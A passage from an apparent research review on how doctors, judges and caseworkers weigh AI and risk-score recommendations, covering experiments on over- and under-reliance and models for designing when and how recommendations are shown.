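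| Kentucky, *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* | Selective use, fading into under-use | Slightly more release, more missed hearings and pretrial crime |
| Dane County trial | No sign of over-reliance on average | Needless cash bail and failures on release, with no overall improvement |
| Green and Chen's lay experiments | Selective use that differed by race | Accuracy of predictions |
| Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac | Selective use, declining over time | Incarceration, sentence length and reoffending |
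| Broward County | Response to both low and high scores | Confinement |
| 340 judges | Selective use that differed by wealth | Hypothetical incarceration |
| Pennsylvania, Pruss | Under-use | What judges said about the tool |
| Public defenders, Abrams and colleagues | Under-use | How often lawyers used the software |

To measure what is lost when a judge defers to a recommendation, a researcher has to know what the judge believed about the defendant before seeing it, whether that belief was well founded, and whether the recommendation changed the judge's action. Albright can identify the effect of a recommendation but not whether the judges' original decisions were right. The Dane County trial measured errors with and without the tool, but it covered only one judge and did not record that judge's beliefs.

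Kentucky's telephone calls included some of the missing information. The officer told the judge about the incident, and the judge gave a reason for each override. But the court data that Albright used don't record what they discussed.

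## What doctors do with AI recommendations

Researchers can record doctors' beliefs in experiments, whereas court data don't include judges' beliefs. They have found that doctors sometimes give a good tool too little weight and sometimes follow a bad one even when clear evidence contradicts it.

### Four ways to read a chest X-ray

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists read past chest X-rays under four conditions: the X-ray alone, with an AI tool's predictions, with the patient's history, or with both. The history contained the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The tool, CheXpert, was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and used no patient history, so the history gave radiologists information that the tool lacked.

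For each patient, the radiologists estimated the probability of several conditions and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main results cover two broad findings, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities around the heart. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, and even when a test exists, doctors order it for only some patients. The researchers therefore used the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists as the correct answer.

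By that standard, the tool was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Given a random patient with a condition and a random patient without it, the tool would give the first a higher score 85% of the time. The best possible combination of a radiologist's estimate and the tool's would raise this to 88%.

Seeing the predictions moved the radiologists' estimates 18% closer to the tool's, but their average error stayed the same and they took about 4% longer. Offering some of them a $120 bonus for accuracy made no significant difference, so lack of effort probably doesn't explain the result.

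The patient's history, by contrast, reduced the average error by 4%, so radiologists have useful information that the tool lacks. The history did not help significantly less when radiologists could also see the tool's predictions. If the predictions had led them to disregard what they knew about the patient, it should have helped less.

The average combines gains and losses that cancelled out. The tool improved radiologists' estimates when it rated a condition very unlikely, and made them worse when its prediction was uncertain. It also improved the estimates of radiologists who had been unsure themselves, and worsened those of radiologists who had been confident, and usually right, that the condition was absent.

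### How radiologists combined two opinions

A person who combined the two sources correctly would not do worse on average, whatever the tool predicted. To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues needed each radiologist's estimates for the same patient with and without the tool. One group of 33 radiologists read every case under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient. Another 35 read each case first without the tool and then with it.

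The researchers fitted this equation to the estimates:

Log odds with the tool = d × (log odds without the tool) + b × (log of the strength of the tool's evidence)

The strength of a piece of evidence is the number by which it multiplies the odds. For a doctor who combines the sources correctly, b and d both equal 1. She measures the strength of the tool's prediction by what it adds to her own reading, while a doctor with correlation neglect measures it as if she hadn't seen the X-ray herself.

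The version with correlation neglect fitted the data far better. In that version, the radiologists gave their own view nearly its full weight (d = 0.88) and gave the tool's output about a quarter of the weight it would deserve if it were independent evidence (b = 0.26).

An invented example shows how these two mistakes interact. Suppose 20% of patients have pneumonia, and a radiologist who sees a hazy patch puts the chance at 50%. The tool puts it at 40%. That is twice the usual rate, so if the score were the only evidence, it would multiply the odds of pneumonia by about 2.7. But the tool has analysed the same patch, and patches caused by pneumonia usually score higher. If a score of 40% is half as common for patches caused by pneumonia as for other patches, the score should halve her odds, lowering her estimate from 50% to about 33%.

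| How she treats the tool's 40% | Her estimate |
|---|---|
| Ignores it | 50% |
| Allows for the overlap | 33% |
| Treats it as independent, at full weight | 73% |
| Treats it as independent, at the weights found in the experiment | 56% |

The radiologist should lower her estimate, but correlation neglect leads her to raise it. Her error is smaller because she gives the tool little weight. If a hospital persuaded her to trust the tool more without correcting the double counting, her estimate would be further from the right answer.

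Agarwal and colleagues checked this explanation by grouping the radiologists' estimates by what would happen if someone treated the tool's prediction as independent evidence. Error in this table is the gap between a stated probability and the panel's answer of 0 or 1. It averaged 0.22 across the experiment. The last row is the weighted average of the others.

| Effect of treating the prediction as independent | Share of estimates | Change in radiologists' error with the tool | Change if they had combined the sources correctly |
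|---|---|---|---|
| Moves the estimate the right way, and not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
| Moves it the right way, but too far | 52.4% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
| Moves it the wrong way | 22.5% | +0.042 | −0.085 |
| All estimates | 100% | about 0 | about −0.08 |

The gains in the first quarter of cases almost exactly offset the losses in the rest. Radiologists who combined the two sources correctly would have cut their error by about a third.

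The researchers also considered whether fear of liability might make radiologists reluctant to rule out a condition, leading them to always report the higher of their own estimate and the tool's. This rule fitted worse, because the radiologists lowered their estimates when the tool was confident that a condition was absent. But nobody could sue them over these readings, so the experiment provides little evidence about how liability affects them at work.

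The explanation also depends on the assumption that the radiologists' unaided estimates reflected everything they noticed in the image. If they didn't, the researchers may have misjudged how much the tool's prediction should have added. The finding that the tool brought no improvement on average doesn't depend on this assumption. Despite that average, 48% of the radiologists did improve with the tool.

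### Advice that researchers made wrong on purpose

CheXpert's mistakes were unplanned, but other researchers have planted mistakes to see whether doctors would catch them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

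| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as inexperienced ones to be right, but they were still wrong more than half the time. The drops of 37 to 60 percentage points compare accuracy after right suggestions with accuracy after wrong ones, so not all of each drop comes from wrong suggestions overturning correct judgements. Some radiologists would have misjudged the same images without any suggestion, and right suggestions probably raised the figures in the middle column.

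A 2023 study led by Sarah Jabbour compared clinicians' accuracy with and without AI predictions. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes how 457 clinicians in 13 American states assessed cases of acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw predictions from a systematically biased AI. Showing them which parts of the chest X-ray the AI had relied on did little to help. The AI's advice evidently led clinicians to miss many diagnoses they could have made without it.

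Chatbots can also give reasons for a wrong diagnosis. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested how this affects doctors in a study in Lahore, Pakistan, with 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI that taught them how to evaluate its answers. Each doctor worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT. Half had access to accurate suggestions for every case, and the other half to suggestions with serious errors in three cases.

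In one case, a 55-year-old woman had drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing and weakness that grew worse during the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a treatable disorder. The planted advice suggested ALS, a fatal nerve disease, and cited muscle test results as support. Bihorac notes that the doctors had never received any such results. A doctor who compared the advice with the file could have noticed that the results were missing.

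Doctors given accurate advice scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. This 11.6-point gap is an average across six cases, only three of which contained errors. If the errors affected only those three cases, the gap in them was about 23 points. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. If the errors affected only those participants, their gap in the three cases was about 33 points.

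All the doctors in this trial had access to ChatGPT, so some of the gap may reflect help from accurate advice rather than harm from wrong advice. They had also all completed 20 hours of training, so the trial can't show whether training reduced the harm. Even after the training, their reasoning still depended on the quality of the advice.

### Wrong labels and evidence from recoveries

Doctors can often learn from what happens to their patients. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether such experience would correct for a faulty AI. The participants were 223 people recruited online who said they worked as doctors and who passed attention checks. They decided whether to give each of 60 patients an invented drug for an invented disease, and immediately saw whether that patient recovered. An AI had supposedly labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to the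 drug and half as less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless.

In the first experiment, with 105 of the participants, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label, so the best policy was to treat everybody. Participants treated 89% of patients labelled highly sensitive but only 56% of the others. They then rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups, the difference between the two recovery rates.

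The numbers of recoveries below follow from the treatment and recovery rates.

| Average per participant, out of 30 patients in each group | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Treated | 26.8 | 16.7 |
| Treated and recovered | 18.8 | 11.7 |
| Recovered, treated or not | 19.4 | 14.4 |
| Participants' rating of the drug | 69.5 | 51 |

The labels looked right because participants followed them. Participants saw five more recoveries among patients labelled highly sensitive, but only because they had treated more of those patients. To notice that the labels were wrong, they had to compare recovery rates among treated patients, which were the same in both groups.

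Participants' rating was almost exactly right for the less sensitive group, where they had seen many patients both with and without the drug. In the highly sensitive group, they followed the label and left only about three patients untreated. That was too few to learn how often people recovered without the drug, so they could not test whether the label was right.

A lack of untreated patients for comparison doesn't fully explain why participants overrated the drug. In the second experiment, with 118 participants, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Participants treated 78% of the highly sensitive group and 37% of the less sensitive group, so they saw about 19 untreated patients there. They still rated the drug's effectiveness at 47 for the less sensitive group and 68 for the highly sensitive group, when both ratings should have been 0.

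Participants had no other information about these patients, so it was reasonable to follow the labels at first, but they mistakenly kept relying on them as contrary evidence accumulated. Vinas and colleagues did not tell participants how the AI worked or whether anyone had tested it. Doctors who knew that it was experimental might have paid more attention to the recoveries. The study also had no group without labels, so some of the overestimate may have come from a general tendency to credit a treatment when most patients get better.

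### A real tool's mistakes under time pressure

Studies that plant errors in the advice show how doctors respond when it is wrong, but not how often a real tool would mislead them. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested a working AI system that made its own mistakes. In the study, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. Each expert assessed 20 images alone, then assessed the same images with the tool at least two weeks later. They had only ten seconds per image for half of the images.

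The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells needed for a common DNA test. If a pathologist wrongly puts a sample above that level, the laboratory may run the test on too little tumour DNA and miss a mutation that matters for treatment.

Experts reversed their judgement to agree with the tool in 67 of 560 assisted estimates. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these, but in the other 38, about 7% of all assisted estimates, they abandoned a correct judgement.

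| | No time limit | Ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Average error alone | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
| Average error with the tool | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |
| Correct judgements overturned | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error when the tool overturned a correct judgement | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |
| Weight given to the tool's estimate | 0.48 | 0.54 |

The tool reduced the average error even though it caused more wrong judgements than it corrected. This can happen because an estimate can move closer to the truth and still end up on the wrong side of the cutoff. Suppose 24% of the cells are tumour cells. A pathologist estimates 18%, the tool says 34%, and she settles on 26%. Her error falls from 6 points to 2, but her estimate is now above the cutoff, so she approves a sample she should have rejected. A hospital that measured only the average error would not detect such mistakes.

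The 7% is a share of all assisted estimates, including those where the tool was right or the expert had been wrong from the start. Among correct judgements followed by wrong advice, the share overturned must therefore be higher. But people often give different answers when they estimate the same image twice, and nobody in the study repeated the task without the tool, so some of the 67 switches might have happened anyway.

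Time pressure didn't change how often experts abandoned correct judgements because of the tool's advice, but the resulting errors were larger. There were only 19 such cases in each condition, so the difference in error size could be due to chance. The evidence that experts gave the tool more weight under time pressure is stronger, since it comes from nearly all the estimates.

More experienced experts relied on the tool less, as Dratsch and colleagues also found, but experts who felt more confident while using it relied on it more. Their confidence may have come from seeing the tool's output match their own judgment, so a doctor's confidence in an AI-assisted diagnosis is weak evidence that she checked it.

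### Advice from a machine and advice from a colleague

*Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) describes a randomized study of internal medicine faculty. The doctors rated AI-generated advice as highly as a human specialist's, and they adopted the recommendations at nearly identical rates whichever source they believed the advice had come from. If doctors deferred to a computer because it is a computer, as automation bias suggests, they should have followed the advice more often when they believed it came from a machine.

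This is evidence against any special deference to machines, at least for written consultations. The experiments by Vinas and colleagues support the same conclusion. In the first experiment, participants' attitudes to AI and how reliable they thought this AI was had no significant effect on how often they treated patients. In an earlier study by the same researchers, members of the public made the same mistakes when wrong labels were not attributed to AI.

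Some comparisons across studies suggest that advice from machines has more influence than advice from people. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people typically moved about 30% of the way towards another person's advice, whereas the experts in their own study moved about halfway towards the tool's. But the studies differed in their tasks, participants and quality of advice. The internists' study is better evidence because it randomly varied the perceived source of the advice.

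Doctors who adopted AI and specialist advice equally often may have followed both too readily. A specialist can also examine the patient and answer questions, which gives doctors reasons for trust that don't automatically apply to an AI's written opinion. If doctors treat the two alike, training them to check any adviser's claims against the patient's file may be more useful than warning them about trusting computers.

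### A screening trial with 106,000 women

The best evidence that AI can improve medical decisions comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard reading or to AI-supported reading. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read most of the mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores, with the AI marking suspicious areas.

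In one trial, radiologists with AI support found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and did not raise more false alarms. The remaining cancers, which doctors diagnosed between screenings, were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Earlier results from the trial had shown that AI support reduced the number of readings radiologists had to do by 44%.

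False alarms would probably have risen sharply if the radiologists had recalled every woman whose mammogram the AI marked. They didn't rise, so the radiologists must have dismissed many of the marks instead of relying on the AI every time, and they still found more cancers.

The two percentages have different denominators. For every 100 cancers in the standard group, radiologists found about 74 at screening and doctors diagnosed 26 later. The published figures imply about 118 cancers in an AI group of the same size, with 95 found at screening and 23 later. Random assignment should have made the true number of cancers about equal, so the extra 18 were cancers that would otherwise have appeared after the trial's follow-up or would never have caused symptoms. The trial's percentages don't distinguish the first kind, where early detection may save lives, from the second, where it leads to unnecessary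 treatment.

### How average accuracy can rise while correct judgements are lost

Like other trials that randomly assign access to a tool, the Swedish trial measured only a net effect. It can't show whether the radiologists also missed some cancers they would have found without AI support.

Suppose 1,000 women have a cancer that screening could find. Two unaided radiologists would detect it in 738 of them, and AI-supported reading would detect it in 805. At least three different outcomes fit those totals.

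| Cancers found with AI support | That unaided radiologists would have found | That they would have missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correct judgements lost | 738 | 67 | 805 |
| 48 lost | 690 | 115 | 805 |
| 100 lost | 638 | 167 | 805 |

In every row, patients are better off on average with the AI. But in the last row, screening with the AI misses cancers in 100 women that two unaided radiologists would have caught. If the hospital could keep the radiologists' unaided judgements as well as the AI's help, it would find 905 cancers instead of 805.

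Some correct judgements could be lost even if no radiologist ever deferred to the AI. When the AI rates a mammogram as low risk, one radiologist reads it instead of two. If the second would have noticed a tumour that the first missed, that judgement is never made.

An AI tool can raise a radiologist's average accuracy but lower it for particular patients. Suppose a tool raises her accuracy by 5 percentage points in cases where it is right and lowers it by 40 points in cases where it is wrong. The tool helps on average as long as it is wrong in fewer than one case in nine. If it is wrong in 5% of all cases, average accuracy rises by almost 3 points. But if it is wrong in 40% of patients with an old surgical scar, accuracy for those patients falls by 13 points. The radiologist knows about the scars from the notes, so her private information is most useful for these patients.

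### Why planted errors overstate everyday harm

Researchers plant many errors in the AI's suggestions so that they have enough cases to study. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the suggestions after the first ten wrong, and Qazi and colleagues put errors in half of the cases for one group. If the radiologists in the mammogram experiment had always responded to the suggestions in the same way, their overall accuracy would have depended heavily on how often the suggestions were wrong.

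| Radiologists | Suggestions always right | Wrong 5% of the time | Wrong 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 76.7% | 61.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 80.5% | 71.3% |

When wrong suggestions are rare, they lower an inexperienced radiologist's overall accuracy by 3 points instead of 18. The benefit of the right suggestions could easily be larger than that.

Experimenters also choose which cases the AI gets wrong. They need cases with a clear answer, and these are often cases that most doctors would get right alone. Real tools may make more of their mistakes on images that are also hard for people. If a tool is wrong in 10 of 100 cases, its errors put about eight correct judgements at risk when unaided doctors would get 85% of those 10 cases right, but only five when they would get half of them right.

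These are reasons to think that planted errors exaggerate the harm per patient, but the harm per error could be at least as large in practice as in the experiments. Frequent planted errors make participants more careful, while a doctor whose tool has been right for months may stop checking it. Doctors also work long hours with interruptions, which experiments usually lack. The planted-error results are best read as an estimate of the harm when a tool fails, which must be multiplied by the tool's actual failure rate to estimate the harm per patient.

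### When doctors should have followed the tool more

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024) measured how much worse doctors do when they reject good advice, which experiments with wrong advice can't show. In their trial of 50 doctors, some could use GPT-4, a language model, as well as their usual resources, and the others had only the usual ones. The typical score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model working alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who didn't have it.

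Those doctors would have done better by copying the model's answers. However, the cases were written summaries, so the model had all the information the doctors had. When the model worked alone, the researchers also wrote its prompts, and the doctors may have asked it less useful questions. The trial shows that doctors under-used the model on these cases, but it doesn't show that they would have nothing to add in a clinic, where they can see the patient.

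Models have improved a great deal since GPT-4. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) cites comparisons in which AI systems did better than doctors at diagnosing complex cases, choosing tests economically and recommending treatment. A commentary from epocrates, a medical reference service, warns that doctors' supervision may sometimes make AI less accurate. It says 75% of studies of algorithmic advice found algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use such advice, which was strongest among experts.

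The more a tool outperforms a doctor, the more of her overrides will be mistakes, unless she has information that it lacks. But an overall comparison of the two isn't enough for her to know when to defer. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, when the tool confidently predicted that a condition was absent, it did better alone than radiologists did using it. When its prediction was uncertain, radiologists did better without it.

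## Designing recommendations that preserve human information

If a tool helps in some cases and does harm in others, a hospital or court can change which cases get a recommendation, how much the tool shows, or when in the process people see the recommendation. Theory supports several of these changes, but researchers have tested only some of them on people, and few on real decisions.

### Recommending detention less often

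If judges follow recommendations to detain too readily, the simplest remedy is to make fewer of them. McLaughlin and Spiess show this in the earlier example with evenly spread signals H (the judge's) and M (the tool's), where the tool recommended detention when M was above 0.5. Call that cutoff m and let the designer choose it. If both error costs are 1 and Δ_II is 2, the paper's formulas give:

Expected loss = m²/4 + 5(1 − m)²/16

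The first term is the loss after a recommendation to release, where no penalty applies. The second is the loss after a recommendation to detain. Without the penalty, the second term would be (1 − m)²/4 and the best cutoff would be 0.5. The penalty makes the second term a quarter larger, so the best cutoff rises to m = 5/9, or 0.556, and fewer defendants are recommended for detention. The loss there is 0.1389, compared with 0.1406 at a cutoff of 0.5. McLaughlin and Spiess prove the direction of the change but don't give these figures, which come from applying their formulas to these costs.

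The penalty had raised the loss from 0.125 to 0.1406, and moving the cutoff recovers only a ninth of that increase. This is partly because a judge who knows about the new cutoff takes a recommendation to detain as a stronger sign of danger, so she releases even fewer of the people who still get one. Moving the cutoff helps more when the penalty is heavy. If Δ_II grows without limit, the best cutoff is 2/3, and it recovers a third of the added loss.

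The best cutoff for advice can differ from the best cutoff for a tool that decides alone, even without a penalty. If a failed release is three times as bad as a needless detention, a tool deciding alone should detain anyone whose risk is above 25%. In this example, the best cutoff for advice is still 50%, because the judge can weigh the two errors herself and an even split between the two recommendations gives her the most information about M.

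McLaughlin and Spiess prove the general result only for small penalties and under assumptions about how the two sources of information relate. A designer also has to know which recommendation people over-follow. The mid-Atlantic bail judges rejected more than half of the recommendations to detain, so they mostly didn't have the problem this remedy addresses.

### Making no recommendation in doubtful cases

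A tool can also recommend release for low values of M, recommend detention for high values, and make no recommendation for values in between. McLaughlin and Spiess assume that a judge faces no penalty for an error when the tool has made no recommendation. The table gives the expected loss for each design, again calculated from their formulas.

| Design | No penalty | Δ_II = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two recommendations, cutoff at 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.141 |
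| Two recommendations, best cutoff | 0.125 | 0.139 |
| No recommendation in the middle, best cutoffs | 0.083 | 0.089 |

The best design makes no recommendation when M is between 0.357 and 0.714 with the penalty, or between 0.333 and 0.667 without it. Adding this third option reduces the loss by 0.050 with the penalty and by 0.042 without it, so most of the gain does not depend on the penalty. It arises because a judge who knows the rule can infer from a missing recommendation that M is in the middle range, so she learns more about M than she would from only two possible messages.

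The design works even if she doesn't make that inference. If she treated these cases as though no tool existed, the loss would rise only to 0.091. The design would work less well if she, or the people who might criticise her, took the missing recommendation as a warning, because the penalty would then return.

With this third option, some design always does at least as well as the human alone and at least as well as the tool alone (Proposition 8). A tool that never recommends anything leaves the judge's decisions unchanged. A tool that always recommends the action it would take itself does at least as well as automation, because the judge overrides it only when she expects to do better even after counting the penalty. The designer can choose the better of these two designs. The result does not guarantee an improvement over the better of the human alone and the tool alone, and it assumes that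 the judge reads her own evidence correctly. But it rules out the earlier case, in which a tool that was right 70% of the time lowered a judge's accuracy from 80% to 70%.

### Withholding a risk score

Withholding a score is harder to justify because it removes information, but McLaughlin and Spiess show that it can help. In their second example, a score above 50% implies a recommendation to detain, and a penalty of 2 stops the judge from releasing anyone with such a score.

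Suppose the tool withholds every score between about 40% and 60%, which covers 41% of defendants. A judge who sees no score infers a risk of 50%, which favours neither action, so she decides on her own evidence. By the paper's formulas, the penalty raises the expected loss from 0.333 to 0.354, and withholding these scores lowers it to 0.340, which undoes about two thirds of the increase. The tool has to withhold some scores below 50%, even though the penalty did no harm there. If it withheld only scores from 50% to 60%, a missing score would imply a risk above 50% and therefore a recommendation to detain.

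Withholding the same scores from a judge who faced no penalty would raise her loss from 0.333 to 0.336. Proposition 10 gives guarantees like those for missing recommendations, but under stricter conditions. The guarantee that the judge does as well as the tool alone requires that a score exactly at her ordinary cutoff favour neither action. The guarantee that she does as well as she would without the tool requires that the average risk favour neither action, because that is the risk she would infer if the tool withheld every score.

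A designer therefore needs to know how large the penalty is, which errors it applies to and how people interpret a missing score. No court has measured all three, but rough estimates may be enough to choose a narrow band, where the possible gain and harm are both small.

### Advice that allows for the human response

A designer who knows what people would decide without advice can limit recommendations to cases where advice would change the decision. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) tested this in an online hiring game with 1,083 people. Each participant decided whether to hire each of 25 invented applicants. Participants saw the job each applicant had applied for, while the algorithm saw only a personality type from A to E. All the engineers were good, compared with 60% of sales applicants and 40% of communications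 applicants. Someone who used either the job or the personality type alone, and used it perfectly, would make 76% of decisions correctly.

| Advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 69.5% |
| What the algorithm would decide alone | 76.2% |
| The same, with no recommendation for types B and C | 78.8% |
| Best advice about applicants who are not engineers | 81.6% |
| The same, with no recommendation for types B and C | 80.1% |

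The algorithms in the second and fourth rows differ only in what they recommend for type E. The paper's tables imply that three of the five type-E applicants were good, and that two of those three were engineers. An algorithm deciding alone should therefore hire all five. But participants could see who the engineers were and often hired them against the advice, so the recommendation mattered mainly for the three who weren't engineers, only one of whom was good. Changing the recommendation to "don't hire" cut the algorithm's accuracy from 76% to 72% but raised the participants' accuracy by more than 5 points.

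Leaving out recommendations led to better decisions than the algorithm's own, but no better than those made with the advice aimed at non-engineers, although a perfectly rational participant would have made only one mistake in 25 under this design. Participants without advice used their own information poorly, scoring 69.5% when 76% was possible, and when a recommendation is missing, these same people must decide the case on their own. Nobody in the game faced blame for disagreeing, so it doesn't test whether withholding advice relieves a deviation penalty.

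The designers of the game knew exactly what participants knew, which is rare in practice. For other settings, the paper derives a rule from records of decisions people made without the tool. The algorithm should recommend an action only where people who chose the opposite were wrong often enough. The required error rate depends on κ, which measures how many times more likely people are to accept advice when they would otherwise have been wrong than when they would have been right. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the threshold is 1/(1 + κ). Suppose radiologists send home 100 patients with similar scans and 40 of them have cancer. If radiologists accept a recommendation to recall patients equally often whether they were right or wrong, κ is 1, the threshold is 50% and the software should make no recommendation. If they accept it twice as often when they were wrong, κ is 2, the threshold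 falls to 33% and the software should recommend recall.

A bail court could apply only half of this rule without further assumptions. It observes outcomes only for people whom judges released, so it can count the mistakes in that group and learn when to recommend detention, but it cannot count the mistakes among people whom judges detained.

### Disclosure and delegation

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) offers a method that requires no theory of why people respond to a tool as they do. It uses one measured curve, V(x), the share of cases people get right when the tool tells them that the probability of a "yes" is x. Someone who followed the tool would be right in a share x or 1 − x of cases, whichever is larger. The designer should automate the decision where V(x) is below that share, because people are making the tool's answer worse, and leave the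 case to a person where V(x) is above it.

A curve showing how often people are right at each reported assessment can help a designer decide how much to tell them. Suppose assessments of 60% and 80% are equally common, and people are right 70% of the time when shown the first and 80% of the time when shown the second, for an average of 75%. The designer could instead report 70% in all these cases. The precise figures are better if people shown 70% are right less than 75% of the time, and the vaguer figure is better if they are right more often. If precise figures are always better, the curve is convex.

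Agarwal and colleagues estimated V in an online experiment in which people judged whether statements were true, using assessments from the language model GPT-4o. They tested five designs in a second experiment, and the curve predicted each design's accuracy to within 1.6 percentage points.

The estimated curve was convex, so the best design showed people the tool's exact assessment. It automated the cases where the tool was confident, because people did worse on those than if they had followed the tool. Giving people the remaining cases without any AI assessment was almost as accurate. This is encouraging for anyone who wants human decisions to carry human information, because people in that design relied only on their own evidence. If a person had to make every decision, as in a bail court, showing the assessment was clearly better than hiding it. A signal with only three levels did about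 as well as the exact figure.

The settings differ, which may explain why these results seem to conflict with the argument for withholding scores. In McLaughlin and Spiess's second example, accuracy drops suddenly just above 50%, where the penalty begins, so V isn't convex there and vaguer information helps. The fact-checkers faced no such penalty. Advice made them put in less effort, but this had little effect on their accuracy. A hospital that knows its patients' eventual diagnoses could estimate its own curve and look for a similar drop.

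The fact-checkers gave the AI too little weight almost entirely because they were overconfident in their own evidence, rather than because they distrusted the AI. Showing people their own error rate might therefore help more than telling them how accurate the AI is. The case for involving people also depends on how good the AI is. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, the best combination of people and AI would barely outperform the AI alone. But the participants were members of the public checking facts with a search engine, and they had no extra information comparable to the patient notes a radiologist can read.

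### Human judgement first

Another way to protect people's own information is to ask for their judgement before showing them the tool's estimate. In the rearrest experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, participants still moved towards the tool's estimate after giving their own. A child-welfare office in Douglas County, Colorado, used the same order for real decisions and got a very different result.

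*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyses transcripts of 41 meetings in which teams decided whether to investigate reports of abuse or neglect. The transcripts cover 207 reports, some of which the county had randomly assigned to teams with access to a risk score. The score, from 1 to 20, predicted whether the child would be removed from home within two years. Teams reviewed the family's history and the new report, reached an initial view, and only then looked at the score.

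The researchers found just two cases in which a high score changed the decision, and no significant association between scores and decisions overall. Workers welcomed scores that matched their view. When a score didn't match, they usually discounted it, saying that it gave too much weight to a family's past or left out something in the current report, such as a child's injury or a parent's recent divorce. The second complaint was correct, because the tool used no information from the current report.

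Workers also disregarded scores in the middle of the range. One called a 12 "a very neutral number for me", and a team found an 8 equally unhelpful. But the scale was misleading. Children with scores below 9 had less than a 5% chance of removal, so the 8 indicated a low risk, and even a score of 20 meant only a 35% chance. The screen showed these percentages, but the workers discussed only the scores.

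Deciding first clearly kept the score from displacing what these workers knew, but it may also have kept them from using a score that could have helped. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised evaluation covering 4,752 referrals of children in Northampton County, where supervisors received a score alongside the standard case records. Access to the score increased foster-care placements and services for the children at highest risk, changed little for the others, and reduced later reports of maltreatment. The two counties differ in more than when staff saw the score, since the Northampton supervisors were making different decisions with a different tool. In both places, however, only the highest scores had much effect, which suggests that an agency could leave out middling scores without losing much.

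The Douglas County transcripts also contain a rare hint of a deviation penalty. In one meeting, workers who wanted to close a case worried that a supervisor would overturn the decision "because of the score". The score changed two decisions, both from closing a case to looking into it. But the meetings took place soon after the tool was introduced, and the workers knew researchers were recording them.

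### Prompts, uncertainty and highlighted facts

Some designers add prompts that make people stop and think before accepting advice. Skitka's students ignored the word "Verify" when it appeared with every instruction, so to work, a prompt probably has to require something, such as a written reason. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, the effect depends on which decisions require a reason. If only overrides do, as in Kentucky, disagreeing takes a fixed amount of extra effort, which pushes people towards the recommendation. If every decision does, the effort is the same either way and the cutoff doesn't move. Nobody has yet compared the two rules in a court or clinic.

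Displaying a tool's uncertainty might discourage people from treating a score as more precise than it is. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) measured how much the arbitrary part of a score affected real decisions at a selective American university. They built two similarly accurate models that predicted admission from the same information but were trained on slightly different years of data. The models placed 73% of the 19,545 applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For each applicant, admissions officers saw the score from one of the two models, chosen at random.

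When the models disagreed, showing the higher score instead of the lower raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the true effect could be as large as 1 point, which is not trivial when only about 4% of these applicants got in. The officers never saw how uncertain the scores were, so the experiment doesn't test whether displaying uncertainty helps. The result does suggest that this office had little over-reliance for such a display to correct. The officers also had essays and recommendation letters to read, and the score came with no recommended action. A judge with a two-paragraph affidavit and a detention recommendation has much less basis for disregarding an arbitrary difference in scores.

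Displaying uncertainty might also help by reducing the blame that judges and doctors face. Mock jurors were more lenient towards radiologists when they knew the software's error rate, and a range printed beside the score would put similar information on record.

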